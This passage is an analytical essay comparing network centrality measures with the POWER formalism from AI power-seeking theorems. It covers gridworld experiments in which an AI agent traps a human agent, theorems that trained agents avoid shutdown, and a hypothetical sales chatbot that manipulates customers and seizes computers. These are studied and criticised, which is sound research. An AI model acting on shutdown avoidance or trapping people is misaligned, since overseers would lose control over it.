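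The kind of exchange also affects how people divide benefits, so two groups with the same network and centrality scores can divide them differently. In the experiments described so far, people negotiate binding agreements. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2015), a review of laboratory studies, contrasts this with reciprocal exchange, in which people do things for each other without knowing whether they will get anything back. In *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999) predicted that people with better alternatives would use their power less in reciprocal exchange. Their laboratory experiment supported some of their specific predictions.

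Strong power may also be uncommon in dense networks. *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* (van Assen, 2010) simulated networks of up to 144 people and found that density mattered most. Strong power was frequent when there were few links, but with many links it disappeared in every type of network except those of buyers and sellers. The theory suggests that two features favour strong power: people with only one possible partner, and an absence of triangles, in which two of a person's partners could also deal with each other. Buyer–seller networks have no triangles at any density, because buyers deal only with sellers. Cook and colleagues' networks had both features if one counts only the 24-point links, so they were unusually favourable to strong power.

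### From bargaining partners to states

Each centrality measure assumes a particular kind of traffic, which *Centrality and network flow* classifies by the routes it can take and how it spreads. An agent moves like the dollar bill in Borgatti and Halgin's example, which is in only one place at a time, whereas someone who passes on gossip still has it.

Borgatti and Halgin point out that the rules of the bargaining experiments prohibit people from passing resources on, and that power doesn't flow either, since D would then gain from having two powerful neighbours. They argue that E has an advantage because no combination of other people's deals can leave E without a partner.

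E's advantage depends on three people competing for E's deals. States, such as a doorway between two rooms, don't compete or bargain for an agent's visits, because only the agent chooses where to go. A step spent in E can't also be spent in D, but a trip that includes E is more likely to include D. Of the ten pairs of nodes on the line, seven have trips that include the left-hand E, and six of those seven also include D. The chance that a trip includes D is therefore 0.86 if it includes that E, compared with 0.80 for all trips. In Cook and colleagues' terms, the relationship between E and D is closer to a positive connection than a negative one.

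A negative β has no counterpart in a lone agent's visits. The discounted visit count weights each step by a power of γ, which is never negative, so a second way of reaching a state can only add to the expected visits of an agent that wanders at random. With β = −0.4, however, two-step walks lower the score. Bonacich notes that his interpretation of the scores as expected numbers of messages no longer holds when β is negative.

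Another difference is that the experiments measured points per deal, which are more like the value of being in a position than the number of visits to it. Even when positions are compared by value, the result does not carry over, because POWER for a far-sighted agent with random rewards is slightly higher at D than at E. Short-sighted agents do land in E more often than in D after one move, partly because an agent at F can only move to E. This resembles the bargaining case, where E also benefits from F's lack of options, except that states do not compete for the agent.

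Cook and colleagues' results would be more relevant if several agents needed the same states and one could keep another out. They could also apply to a program that bargains with people or other programs, but its place in the exchange network would help predict what it earns rather than which states it visits. If a lone agent avoided central states, the reason would have to lie in its rewards, its training or penalties for moving.

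## Gridworld mazes with one agent and with two

Two agents might get in each other's way at central states, a problem a lone agent doesn't have. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (Simon Suo) (2022) calculated POWER in small gridworlds, first for one agent and then for two. Their results map the value of states and don't record which states agents visited.

### One agent in a maze

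In the simplest experiment, an agent on a 3 × 3 grid can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right. Harris and Suo gave each cell a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, calculated the optimal policy, and repeated this for many sets of rewards to estimate each cell's POWER. The centre scored highest, followed by the edges and then the corners. Degree, closeness and betweenness all rank the cells the same way, so this grid cannot show which of them POWER most resembles.

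In a maze with 31 open cells on a 7 × 7 grid, at a discount rate of 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Cells of the same kind had about the same POWER. Degree predicts this pattern, as it did for short-sighted agents on the five-node line.

Harris and Suo then raised the discount rate in stages to 0.99. The highest POWER values moved from junctions all over the maze to a few cells near its middle. They compared two junctions that offer the same number of moves. The agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom right corner from the first, but it can reach any cell within seven steps from the second. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, but a far-sighted agent has more at the second. They found the same change on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

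A maze of nine cells is small enough to compare POWER with the centrality measures directly. It has a corridor of three cells with a junction at each end, and each junction also leads to two dead ends. The values below follow from the definitions and are not published results. The passage probability is for an agent that travels from one random cell to a different random cell.

| Cell | Neighbours | Sum of distances | Passage probability | POWER as γ → 0 | POWER at γ = 0.99 |
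|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of corridor | 2 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.895 |
| Other corridor cells | 2 | 19 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.895 |
| Junction | 3 | 22 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.893 |
| Dead end | 1 | 29 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.890 |

The short-sighted agent has the most POWER at the junctions, as degree predicts. The far-sighted agent has the most in the corridor, because with a long horizon, being near the rest of the maze matters more than having one extra move. The corridor also ranks first by closeness and betweenness.

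Harris and Suo describe this change as POWER becoming concentrated in fewer states, and suggest that agents might compete for them. But their animated map rescales its colours to the lowest and highest values at each discount rate, so small differences can look large. In the nine-cell maze, the gap between the best and worst cells shrinks from a sixth of the highest value to about half a percent. The central cells rank highest for a far-sighted agent, but it loses only a small share of its total reward by starting elsewhere.

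Higher POWER does not reliably predict the agent's next move, as the detour example showed. The maps are even less useful for predicting where the agent will stay, because a sufficiently far-sighted agent is equally likely to settle in any of the 31 cells.

### A human agent and an AI agent

Extending POWER to two agents is difficult because each agent's optimal policy depends on what the other does. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither agent would gain by switching alone, may not settle the agents' POWER, because a game can have several equilibria with different values. Harris and Suo avoid this problem by having the agents learn one after the other. Stavrianos had already worked with Turner on POWER in games with several players.

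The first agent, H, represents a human. It learns the best policy for its rewards while the second agent, A, moves at random. H's policy is then fixed, and A, which represents a powerful AI, learns the best policy for its own rewards given what H does. Harris and Suo chose this order because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed by comparison.

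A state is now a pair of positions, one for each agent. The POWER of H in state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_H^{\pi_H}(s \mid \gamma, \pi_A) - R_H(s)\right],$$

where $R_H$ is H's reward function and $V_H^{\pi_H}$ is the value of H's policy $\pi_H$ when A follows its policy $\pi_A$. The average is over the rewards of both agents. A's POWER has the same form with the roles exchanged. The two are not on an equal footing, because A's policy is the best response to H's, while H's policy was the best response to an agent that no longer exists.

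Harris and Suo controlled how similar the agents' goals were by varying the correlation between their rewards. For a correlation of 0.3, they gave both agents identical rewards with probability 0.3 and independent rewards otherwise. At a correlation of 1, the agents have the same POWER in every state, since they always receive the same reward. On the 3 × 3 grid, H then had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). H benefits more from A's freedom to move than from its own, because A is better at pursuing their common goal.

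With independent rewards, H had less POWER when A was in the centre. Over the 81 states of the 3 × 3 grid, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. This correlation reached zero only when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. Harris and Suo call the negative correlation "instrumental misalignment-by-default", meaning that states good for one agent tend to be bad for the other even if their goals are unrelated.

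The two agents, H and A, can share a cell and pass through each other, so the maze has 31 × 31 = 961 states. With independent rewards and γ = 0.1, the correlation between their POWER was −0.54. H's POWER was highest when H was at a junction and A was at a dead end. For one position of H, its POWER was 0.680 when A was in a corridor and 0.653 when A was at a junction. A's POWER depended on its own position but hardly at all on H's.

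### Why A's options reduce H's POWER

H does worse when A has more moves, even if the two agents can pass through each other, because Harris and Suo gave each agent a separate random reward for every *pair* of positions. Whenever A moves, H faces a new set of rewards.

The effect can be calculated for very short-sighted agents. Suppose H can choose among $m$ cells (including its own) and A among $k$. H learned its policy when A moved at random, so it chooses the cell with the highest average reward over A's $k$ possible positions. H's POWER is therefore the expected value of the highest of $m$ averages, each taken over $k$ random rewards. As $k$ grows, the averages get closer to 1/2 and H gains less by choosing among them. The table gives the results, again calculated from the definitions.

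| H's position | A at a dead end | A in a corridor | A at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.649 |
| Corridor | 0.675 | 0.642 | 0.623 |
| Dead end | 0.617 | 0.595 | 0.582 |

If H is at a junction in the comparison above, the calculated values are 0.673 and 0.649, close to the 0.680 and 0.653 that Harris and Suo found at γ = 0.1. A knows H's policy, so it can predict H's move and take the best of its own $k$ rewards. A's POWER is therefore 0.67, 0.75 or 0.80, which depends on A's position but not on H's.

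H therefore loses POWER because it can't predict A's move, not because A takes anything from it. On the five-node line, the same calculation gives a correlation of −0.48 between the agents' POWER, even though neither can obstruct the other. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, neither agent's position would affect the other's POWER, and the correlation over all 961 states of the maze would be exactly zero. So the negative correlation in these experiments is not evidence that agents compete for central cells.

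### When the agents cannot share a cell

Harris and Suo next barred the agents from occupying the same cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 states and lets one agent block the other. This rule had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents.

| Discount rate | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

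For short-sighted agents, the main change is that being next to each other is bad for both, since each may lose a move. In the comparison above, A's corridor cell is directly to the left of H, and the rule lowers H's POWER in that state from 0.680 to 0.640. With A at the junction, H's POWER barely changes, from 0.653 to 0.651, so that state is now the better one for H. Because both agents lose POWER in the same states, the correlation becomes less negative. Harris and Suo calculated only the value of being adjacent, not how often the agents were adjacent, though they say that the agents "collaborate" to avoid each other.

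The rule lets one far-sighted agent trap the other. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. H's POWER is much lower in two cells of this corridor when A is close enough to block the exit, and A's POWER is highest in these same states. In Harris and Suo's example, A is still two steps from the blocking position. The effect appeared quite suddenly as they raised γ above 0.9.

Part of the change from −0.32 to −0.45 may come from leaving out the 31 states in which the agents share a cell. If A is in a central cell, H cannot be there too, so leaving out these states slightly reduces the chance that both are well placed. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for at most 0.03 of the 0.13 change, which leaves most of it to be explained by blocking.

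The value of trapping H also depends on the rewards. Since A's reward depends on both positions, it may be highest when H is in the corridor, and A can keep H there by blocking the exit. If A's reward depended only on its own position, trapping H would help only by keeping H out of A's way. The experiment shows that a far-sighted agent can gain from controlling another agent's movements, but it gives little evidence of how often that would happen with other goals.

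Harris and Suo describe their results as examples, not a systematic study. They showed only a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran. Early tests suggested that the results depend quite strongly on the policy A follows while H is learning. If that policy is deterministic instead of random, H tends to be easier for A to exploit later. They released their code as POWERplay, a Python toolkit that others can use to reproduce the maps or calculate POWER in their own environments.

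### Blocking and bargaining

Because the agents cannot share a cell, an agent in a cell keeps the other out of it, just as a deal with one person ruled out a deal with another in the bargaining experiments of the previous section. A dead end also resembles position F on the bargaining line, since its only exit leads through one neighbouring cell. The best place to block is not always the most central one. On a line of five cells, an agent in an E cell can confine another to the end next to it, whereas an agent in the middle leaves the other agent two cells to move in.

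But A doesn't benefit as E did from people outbidding one another, because H has nothing to offer A in exchange for being let out of the corridor. Blocking also restricts A, which has to stay at the exit for as long as it wants to keep H inside. And H can't learn to stay out of the corridor, because its policy is fixed before A begins to learn, whereas a person in a weak bargaining position can change their offers.

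The most central position did not become a disadvantage either. In the far-sighted experiments without the rule, each agent generally had more POWER in more central cells. Adding the rule created some especially valuable states near the upper right corridor. Accounting for them would require a score for pairs of positions, because the same cell is worth more to A when H is in the corridor than when H is elsewhere.

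### Traffic with many agents

Research on multi-agent pathfinding, which plans collision-free routes for groups of robots, comes closer to measuring visits. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (Arita and Okumura, 2026) simulates 800 agents for 500 steps on several maps. Each agent receives a new random destination whenever it reaches its current one. Two agents can't occupy the same node at once or swap places along an edge. Without these two restrictions, this would be the random-destination model, in which betweenness predicts the traffic exactly.

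The restrictions soon make that forecast impossible. In the earlier example of two rooms with five states each, an optimal agent that keeps receiving new destinations spends 23.4% of its steps in the doorway. Five independent agents would therefore average 1.17 in the doorway at a time, but it holds only one. The others have to wait, presumably many of them in the states beside the doorway. Betweenness still identifies where the queue forms but no longer gives the right number of visits.

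How agents deal with such queues depends on the planner. If each agent moves straight towards its destination, many choose the same nodes and obstruct one another. Arita and Okumura's method gives each agent a short suggested path that avoids expected collisions, and updates it at every step. On a map with bottlenecks, agents using it reached 81% more destinations per step than agents using an established planner. Their heat maps show that agents' stops cluster under simple planners and are spread more evenly with guidance. The graph and the distribution of destinations are the same in both cases, so no centrality score computed from the graph alone could predict both patterns.

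The layout still affects where agents go. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (Lee, Motes and colleagues, 2025) uses betweenness to show where paths have to pass. In small spaces, a few central nodes carry most of the traffic, while in large open spaces the traffic is more spread out. Agents in an open space can easily avoid a busy node, but agents that must go through a doorway have no other route.

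The amount of traffic is also not the same as the amount of conflict. *Congestion Mitigation Path Planning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Navigation in Dense Environments*, a 2025 paper, measures congestion at a node $v$ by

$$C(v) = \prod_{e}(f_e + 1) - 1,$$

where the product covers the edges leading into $v$ and $f_e$ is the number of agents that enter along edge $e$. If 20 agents all arrive along one edge, *Congestion Mitigation Path Planning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Navigation in Dense Environments* (2025) gives the node a score of 20. If five arrive along each of four edges, the score is 1,295. A count of visits would be 20 in both cases, although agents arriving from four directions are much more likely to have to wait for one another.

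*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) also examines how one agent affects another. It introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that learns to help the user. The user and bystander each receive a new random goal whenever they reach their current one. The researchers estimate every agent's empowerment while the assistant learns, so they also measure what agents could do rather than where they go.

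Counting visits in these gridworlds would be a good test of centrality. The user and bystander follow a standard shortest-path algorithm, so betweenness would predict their traffic when no other agents are in the way, except where several routes are equally short. If the bystander visited central cells less often after the assistant had learned to help the user, the drop would show how much access to those cells the assistant had taken from it.

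## Disputes over which states and which goals to assume

Every forecast so far starts from a given state graph and distribution of goals. With a real agent, someone has to decide what counts as a state and which goals are likely. Critics of the power-seeking theorems dispute both choices, and most of their objections also apply to centrality.

### States that record the past

Ofer, a commenter on Turner's posts, objected that POWER depends on arbitrary decisions about what to include in a state. Turner quotes the objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. If a student writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller makes the blog part of the state, no two sequences of actions can lead to the same state. The graph becomes a tree that branches evenly, and all the states the student could be in at a given time have equal POWER.

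For example, a robot might have a battery that it can't recharge. At each step it can rest, which uses no charge, or work, which takes the battery from full to half or from half to empty. Once the battery is empty, neither action has any effect. If the state is just the battery level, the graph is a one-way line of three states. For a far-sighted robot with random rewards, POWER is 3/4 at full, 2/3 at half and 1/2 at empty. The half-full state has a betweenness of 1, because it lies on the route from full to empty, and the other two have 0.

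If the state also includes a record of the robot's first three choices, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states. Every state has two outgoing edges until the record is complete. Whether the robot rests or works first, it can reach four complete records, so its POWER is 4/5. In a one-way tree, a state's betweenness is the number of states before it multiplied by the number after it, which gives 0, 6, 4 and 0 for records of zero, one, two and three choices. Degree and betweenness now depend only on how many choices the robot has made, so the states after resting twice and after working twice both have a betweenness of 4, although the battery is full in one and empty in the other.

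The record also changes the forecast of what the robot does. The table is for a far-sighted robot that starts with a full battery and makes ten choices. Every state has an independent random reward. The numbers come from counting resting places.

| What the state includes | Working is the best first move | Ends full | Ends half full | Ends empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery level only | 67% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
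| Battery level and all ten choices | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| Battery level and the choices made before it ran out | 18% | 2% | 18% | 80% |

The second row has 1,024 possible records. The battery is still full in only one of them and half full in ten, so the best record almost always has an empty battery.

Turner objected in the discussion that a log like this keeps recording an agent's choices even after the agent is dead, which no camera or diary could do. The third row corrects for this by ending the record when the battery runs out. Ofer agreed that the tree argument fails if an agent can lose its influence over the world, but thought it still covers many realistic cases, even without a log. If a state specifies the position of every atom, it contains traces of everything the agent has done, so different sequences of actions lead to different states.

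The battery works the same way in all three rows, but the forecasts differ because each record has its own reward. If rewards depended only on the battery level, records with the same level would be worth the same, and every row would match the first. One should therefore calculate centrality on a graph that treats two situations as separate states only if they differ in what the agent can do next or in how well they satisfy some goal it might have.

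In the Wikipedia game of Ziomek and colleagues, for example, betweenness on the ordinary graph of links is still the right score for optimal players. Each model sees a list of the pages it has visited, so its state graph is, strictly speaking, a tree of routes. But the target is a page, and the route doesn't affect whether the model has reached it.

Smaller details can also change how states rank. Suppose a pillar stands in the middle node of the five-node line, and the designer represents its two sides as separate states, each connected to both E nodes. Each side then has a betweenness of 2, down from 4 for the undivided middle, while each E node rises from 3 to 4.5, partly because there is now an extra destination. The E nodes now rank first, even though the robot's trips between places are the same. Adding up the two sides and counting the middle as one destination restores the original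 forecast.

### Duplicated endings

Turner once accepted that the theorems rest on subjective modelling choices, but now rejects that view. In an example from *MDPs are not subjective*, an agent can go down to a final state or right to a region with three final states. If it is far-sighted and has random rewards, it goes right three times in four. But someone could claim that the lower state is really a million states that only look alike. The agent would then go down 99.9997% of the time.

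The Pac-Man result raises the same problem, because one could ask why the single "game over" state shouldn't be treated as five googolplex different states. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros.) Turner answers that a program receives observations in a particular format and chooses from a particular set of actions, and that these, together with the rules of the game, determine the state graph. The claim that there are five googolplex endings is therefore a factual claim about the program's inputs, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal agents would tend to die immediately.

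Extra endings have this effect only if the agent can choose among them. If going down led to one of the million states at random, the agent would expect a reward of about 1/2. It would go down only if all three states on the right were worth less than that, which happens one time in eight. Duplicating the ending can therefore raise the chance of going down from 1/4 to almost 1 or lower it to 1/8, and the state graph alone does not show which case applies.

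The duplicates don't change the raw betweenness scores on the right. The state just right of the start lies on four routes with or without them. But with random destinations, the share of trips from the start that touch this state falls from 5/6 to about five in a million. Duplicates on one side of a graph don't change the relative traffic on the other side, so a forecast comparing two states on the right still holds even though a forecast of how often agents visit either one is now wrong.

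Other commenters replied that Turner had only moved the subjective choice to an earlier stage, because someone still decides which observations and actions the agent gets, and the same task allows many designs. Turner agreed that the encoding need not be unique. One can make a forecast without running the agent by combining the dynamics of the environment with one's beliefs about the agent's design and about its goals given that design.

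This seems right for an agent whose design is known. It is less helpful for forecasts about systems nobody has built yet, where a method that works without knowing the goals would be most useful. If the forecaster is 90% sure that the battery robot's state is just the battery level and thinks there is a 10% chance it is the full record, the chance of an empty battery is 40%, compared with 33% if the full record is ruled out. A small doubt about the encoding matters because the two encodings give very different forecasts.

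### A chatbot that only produces text

Ofer also proposed the case of a chatbot salesperson, where the natural way to encode the state is as a record of all the conversation text so far. If the text can continue even after the customer has closed the window, every message leaves the same number of possible continuations, and POWER is the same for all conversations of equal length. Turner agreed and concluded that optimal policies have no general tendencies in this model, because no event in the world can change the chatbot's ability to produce text.

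Ofer thought this missed the danger that a capable chatbot rewarded for the customer's payments might manipulate the customer, take control of other computers and stop anyone from interfering. Turner answered that this was an incentive under one reward function, whereas the theorems concern most reward functions. They had also been picturing different models, since Ofer's state covered the whole physical world, including the customer's bank, and Turner's contained only text.

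Random rewards are a poor model of a chatbot's goals. If every possible text had its own independent reward, the best text would almost certainly be gibberish, since nearly all strings of words are. Trained chatbots write sentences, so their goals, if they have any, must be far from random over texts. Ofer suggested weighting goals by how likely people are to encounter an AI system that pursues them, with more weight on goals that are simple to specify. Turner agreed that POWER can be calculated with such a distribution, but did not find it obvious that this would produce the tendencies Ofer expected.

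Centrality on the tree of texts cannot help settle this, because it depends only on the length of the conversation. Forecasting whether a chatbot will get into a bank account would require a graph of accounts and computers, and some reason to think the chatbot's goals concern them.

### Agents that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli extend the theory to agents that are not optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They describe a decision-maker by the probability $p(X \mid \theta)$ that it brings about an outcome in the set $X$ when its settings are θ. The settings could be the rewards that it tries to maximise or those that someone uses to train it. The decision-maker is retargetable from set $A$ to set $B$ if there is a rearrangement φ of the settings such that, for every θ,

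$$p(B \mid \theta) < p(A \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; p(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < p(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

A single rearrangement turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$, so at least as many arrangements of any given setting favour $B$ as favour $A$. If $n$ rearrangements do this and no two ever produce the same result, at least $n$ times as many arrangements favour $B$ as favour $A$.

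Suppose Pac-Man can end the game by dying to a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple, and values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An optimal agent dies under two of the six possible orders and survives under the other four. So does an agent that always picks the worst outcome. An agent that always goes to the ghost is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to show that the forecast depends on whether rewards are assigned to moves or to later outcomes. The player starts with five possible moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If every move has its own reward, four times as many arrangements of rewards favour some other move as favour the ladder. If the rewards belong to later outcomes instead, and the player will die unless it goes down, most arrangements favour the ladder. Degree therefore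 suits an agent rewarded for moves, while the number of reachable outcomes suits an agent rewarded for outcomes, even though the state graph is the same for both.

They next consider whether a trained agent leaves the first room. If the agent can choose any screen it could be seeing after 1,000 steps, it will nearly always leave, because far more of those screens require leaving than staying. Part of the difference comes from the many combinations of points and carried items, so the strength of this result depends on how states are encoded. For example, removing the score from the display would change the number of distinct screens without changing the rooms.

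With learning algorithms, the result also depends on exploration. Suppose the training reward gives a fixed value to each key, sword, torch and amulet that the player holds at the end. DQN, a well-known method for learning Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such values, so changing them cannot retarget it to the rest of the level. A better algorithm could find a sword three rooms away. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if this algorithm stays in the first room for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword would make it leave. However, their own list of outcomes includes holding both items, so if both have positive value, leaving would always be best. They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, to be more retargetable still.

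From this, Turner and Tadepalli conclude that as training methods improve, most settings will produce agents that seek power. They exclude agents whose goals match human interests, agents that are not retargetable, and perhaps agents that are retargetable only over single moves. But engineers choose the settings, and a method flexible enough to train an agent to leave the room can also train it to stay. Turner and Tadepalli note that if only the starting state gives reward, any reasonable method will learn to stay there.

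If the first room has only one exit, every agent that finishes outside the room must have crossed it, so at least as many agents cross the exit as finish outside. This forecast needs no assumption about goals or learning. It holds for optimal and random agents, and also for DQN, which had no agents finish outside. Betweenness also predicts how many trips cross the exit, which requires capable agents and destinations spread over the whole level.

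### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, replace random goals with goals consistent with an agent's training. They assume the agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the one its trainers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in its training states is optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. A reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit this training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

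The theorem concerns an agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and other actions lead to states that it can visit again and again. Write $r(\text{off})$ for the reward of shutdown, which the agent gets only once, and $r(s)$ for the reward of a state $s$ that it can revisit. Let $V$ be the discounted number of visits it can make to $s$. If shutdown is optimal, then

$$r(\text{off}) \ge V\, r(s),$$

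so when $V$ is greater than 1, shutdown must have the higher reward. Swapping the two rewards then makes it better to go to $s$ than to shut down. The swap doesn't affect any training state, so the new reward function is still compatible with the training. If the agent can do this with $n$ different states, it avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal drawn at random from those compatible with its training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that the discount factor γ is high, and that no training state can be reached from the new state. They present these assumptions as simplifications for later work to relax.

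The number $n$ resembles the local counts behind closeness and empowerment. If the agent can stay in a state that is $\ell$ moves away, $V$ is $\gamma^{\ell-1}/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $V$ is above 1 for such states up to 22 moves away, so $n$ counts the suitable states within that distance.

How one represents shutdown affects the forecast more than $n$ does. Suppose the agent can either shut down or go to any of three states and stay there, with γ = 0.9 and independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees that it avoids shutdown under at least 75% of goals. If shutdown yields its reward only once, the exact figure is 99.975%, because staying in another state yields a discounted total of ten times that state's reward. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the agent stays in the shutdown state and collects its reward at every step, so it would avoid shutdown under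 exactly 75% of goals.

The assumption that training picks a goal at random is the hardest to defend. Compatibility doesn't limit the rewards of states outside training, so a typical compatible goal gives them values unrelated to the rewards in training. An agent with such a goal would have no particular reason to run to the end of a new CoinRun level. The real agent did run there, which suggests that it had learned something simple that correlated with reward in training. Defenders can reply that the theorem is meant to predict only that the agent avoids shutdown, and that a simple goal such as reaching the end of the level would also give it a reason to do so. That is plausible, but it is an argument about particular goals, and the count of $n/(n+1)$ adds little to it.

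In unfamiliar territory, centrality forecasts are the same for goals drawn at random from the compatible set as for random rewards, but a systematic preference changes the forecasts. Suppose far-sighted agents start anywhere on the five-node line. Suppose also that training has made the left end the best state for half of them, and that each of the other four states is equally likely to be best for the rest. The passage probabilities, calculated from the definitions, are as follows:

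| Node, from left to right | Each state equally likely to be best | Left end best half the time |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| D | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| F | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The middle barely changes, because agents going to the left end from the right side still have to cross it. The left end changes most, and betweenness, which is zero there, does not predict this. Changing only the *distribution* of reward values, for example from uniform to skewed, would not change the first column, as long as no state is favoured and there are no ties.

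### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad gives several reasons why the theorems do not show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. One is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which would matter if a system were already trying to disempower people but doesn't show that it would try. Keeping options open also need not require harming people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

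A second objection is that the problem in the model may be too easy to fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which every state leads to every other and none leads out. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. For example, with 97 states in Dreamland and three resting places outside, a far-sighted agent with random rewards would enter 97% of the time.

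This resembles the duplicated "game over" state, but Turner's answer to that case doesn't work here, because someone could build Dreamland and the agent's inputs could distinguish its states. According to Thorstad, defenders can either accept that most agents would enter, so Dreamland solves the problem, or reply that a sophisticated agent would value all forms of sheep-counting about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If many similar states should count as one, the number of states in a region no longer indicates how likely agents are to go there.

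The second option seems clearly right for real agents, but it also creates a problem for centrality. Adding Dreamland to a graph gives its states very high degrees and makes its entrance a major bottleneck. Someone ranking states by either measure would focus most of their monitoring there, even though an agent with an ordinary task would have no reason to enter.

Thorstad's last objection concerns swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2. It will shut down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it do something else. Thorstad compares a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options raises the share of value arrangements that put a crime first from 1/2 to 3/4, but does not make the person any more likely to commit one. That likelihood depends on how the person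 came to have their values, and Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues' model includes neither learning nor training.

Defenders can point to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which takes account of training. But its rearrangements apply to exactly the states that training never reached, so we can still ask a narrower version of Thorstad's question: could the agent easily have had the swapped values in those states? For an agent that generalises well, the answer may be no. Thorstad thinks that broad training makes large errors less likely, and notes that many known cases involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to open chests with keys and then collected keys while ignoring the chests.

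Another reply is that a warning needs less certainty than a forecast. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. This is a fair point about how much evidence should prompt caution, but it doesn't show that counting arrangements gives the right probability or that the trouble would occur in a central state.

### When power does not rank the options

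Tarsney avoids some of these problems by assuming less. In this model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and only the outcome has value. The agent's power at any point is the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it can still bring about. If one option leaves open every lottery that another does, and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first option. If that option extends the set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

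Tarsney argues that survival usually meets the weaker condition, since a surviving agent can typically do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death. This argument doesn't depend on counting states. An option that includes everything another offers is at least as good for *every* goal, so a biased distribution of goals can't reverse the result.

However, the guarantee holds only if the agent loses nothing by waiting. When the battery robot's state is just the battery level, resting first keeps open every option that working first does. Yet working is the best first move for two thirds of random rewards, because a robot rewarded more for a lower battery level loses a little by waiting. If the state also includes the record of choices, the guarantee no longer applies, since no record that starts with "rest" is the same as one that starts with "work". Betweenness is inconsistent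 with the guarantee even when the state is just the battery level, because it ranks the half-full battery above the full one, which has all the same options and one more.

In most pairs of options, neither contains the other. To prove that power cannot rank them all, Tarsney compares the option to rule out one outcome with the option to make one outcome more likely. With four outcomes, the first option removes one and leaves the other three equally likely. The second gives one outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The table shows the expected value of each option when the agent uses it as well as possible.

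| The agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one of the four outcomes wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that likes only one wants a better chance of getting it. These two goal distributions lead to opposite choices, even though neither favours any outcome in advance. If the four values are instead independent and uniform, each option is best half the time.

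A centrality measure gives every state a number, so it either ranks one of these two positions above the other or ranks them equally. Any of these rankings will be wrong for some distribution of goals. POWER has the same limitation once its reward distribution is fixed. A better formula cannot fix this, because the missing information is about the goals rather than the graph.

The proof relies on choices with random results. If each choice has only one possible result and only the final outcome matters, the number of outcomes an option leaves open ranks all options correctly for any distribution of goals that favours no outcome in advance, whether agents are easy or hard to please. The problem can return without randomness if there are also rewards along the way, as with the agent that chose between one resting place and a cycle of two. Defenders can also assume a particular distribution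 of goals, which, as Tarsney points out, lets them calculate how likely each choice is. The accuracy of their forecast then depends on how good the evidence for that distribution is.
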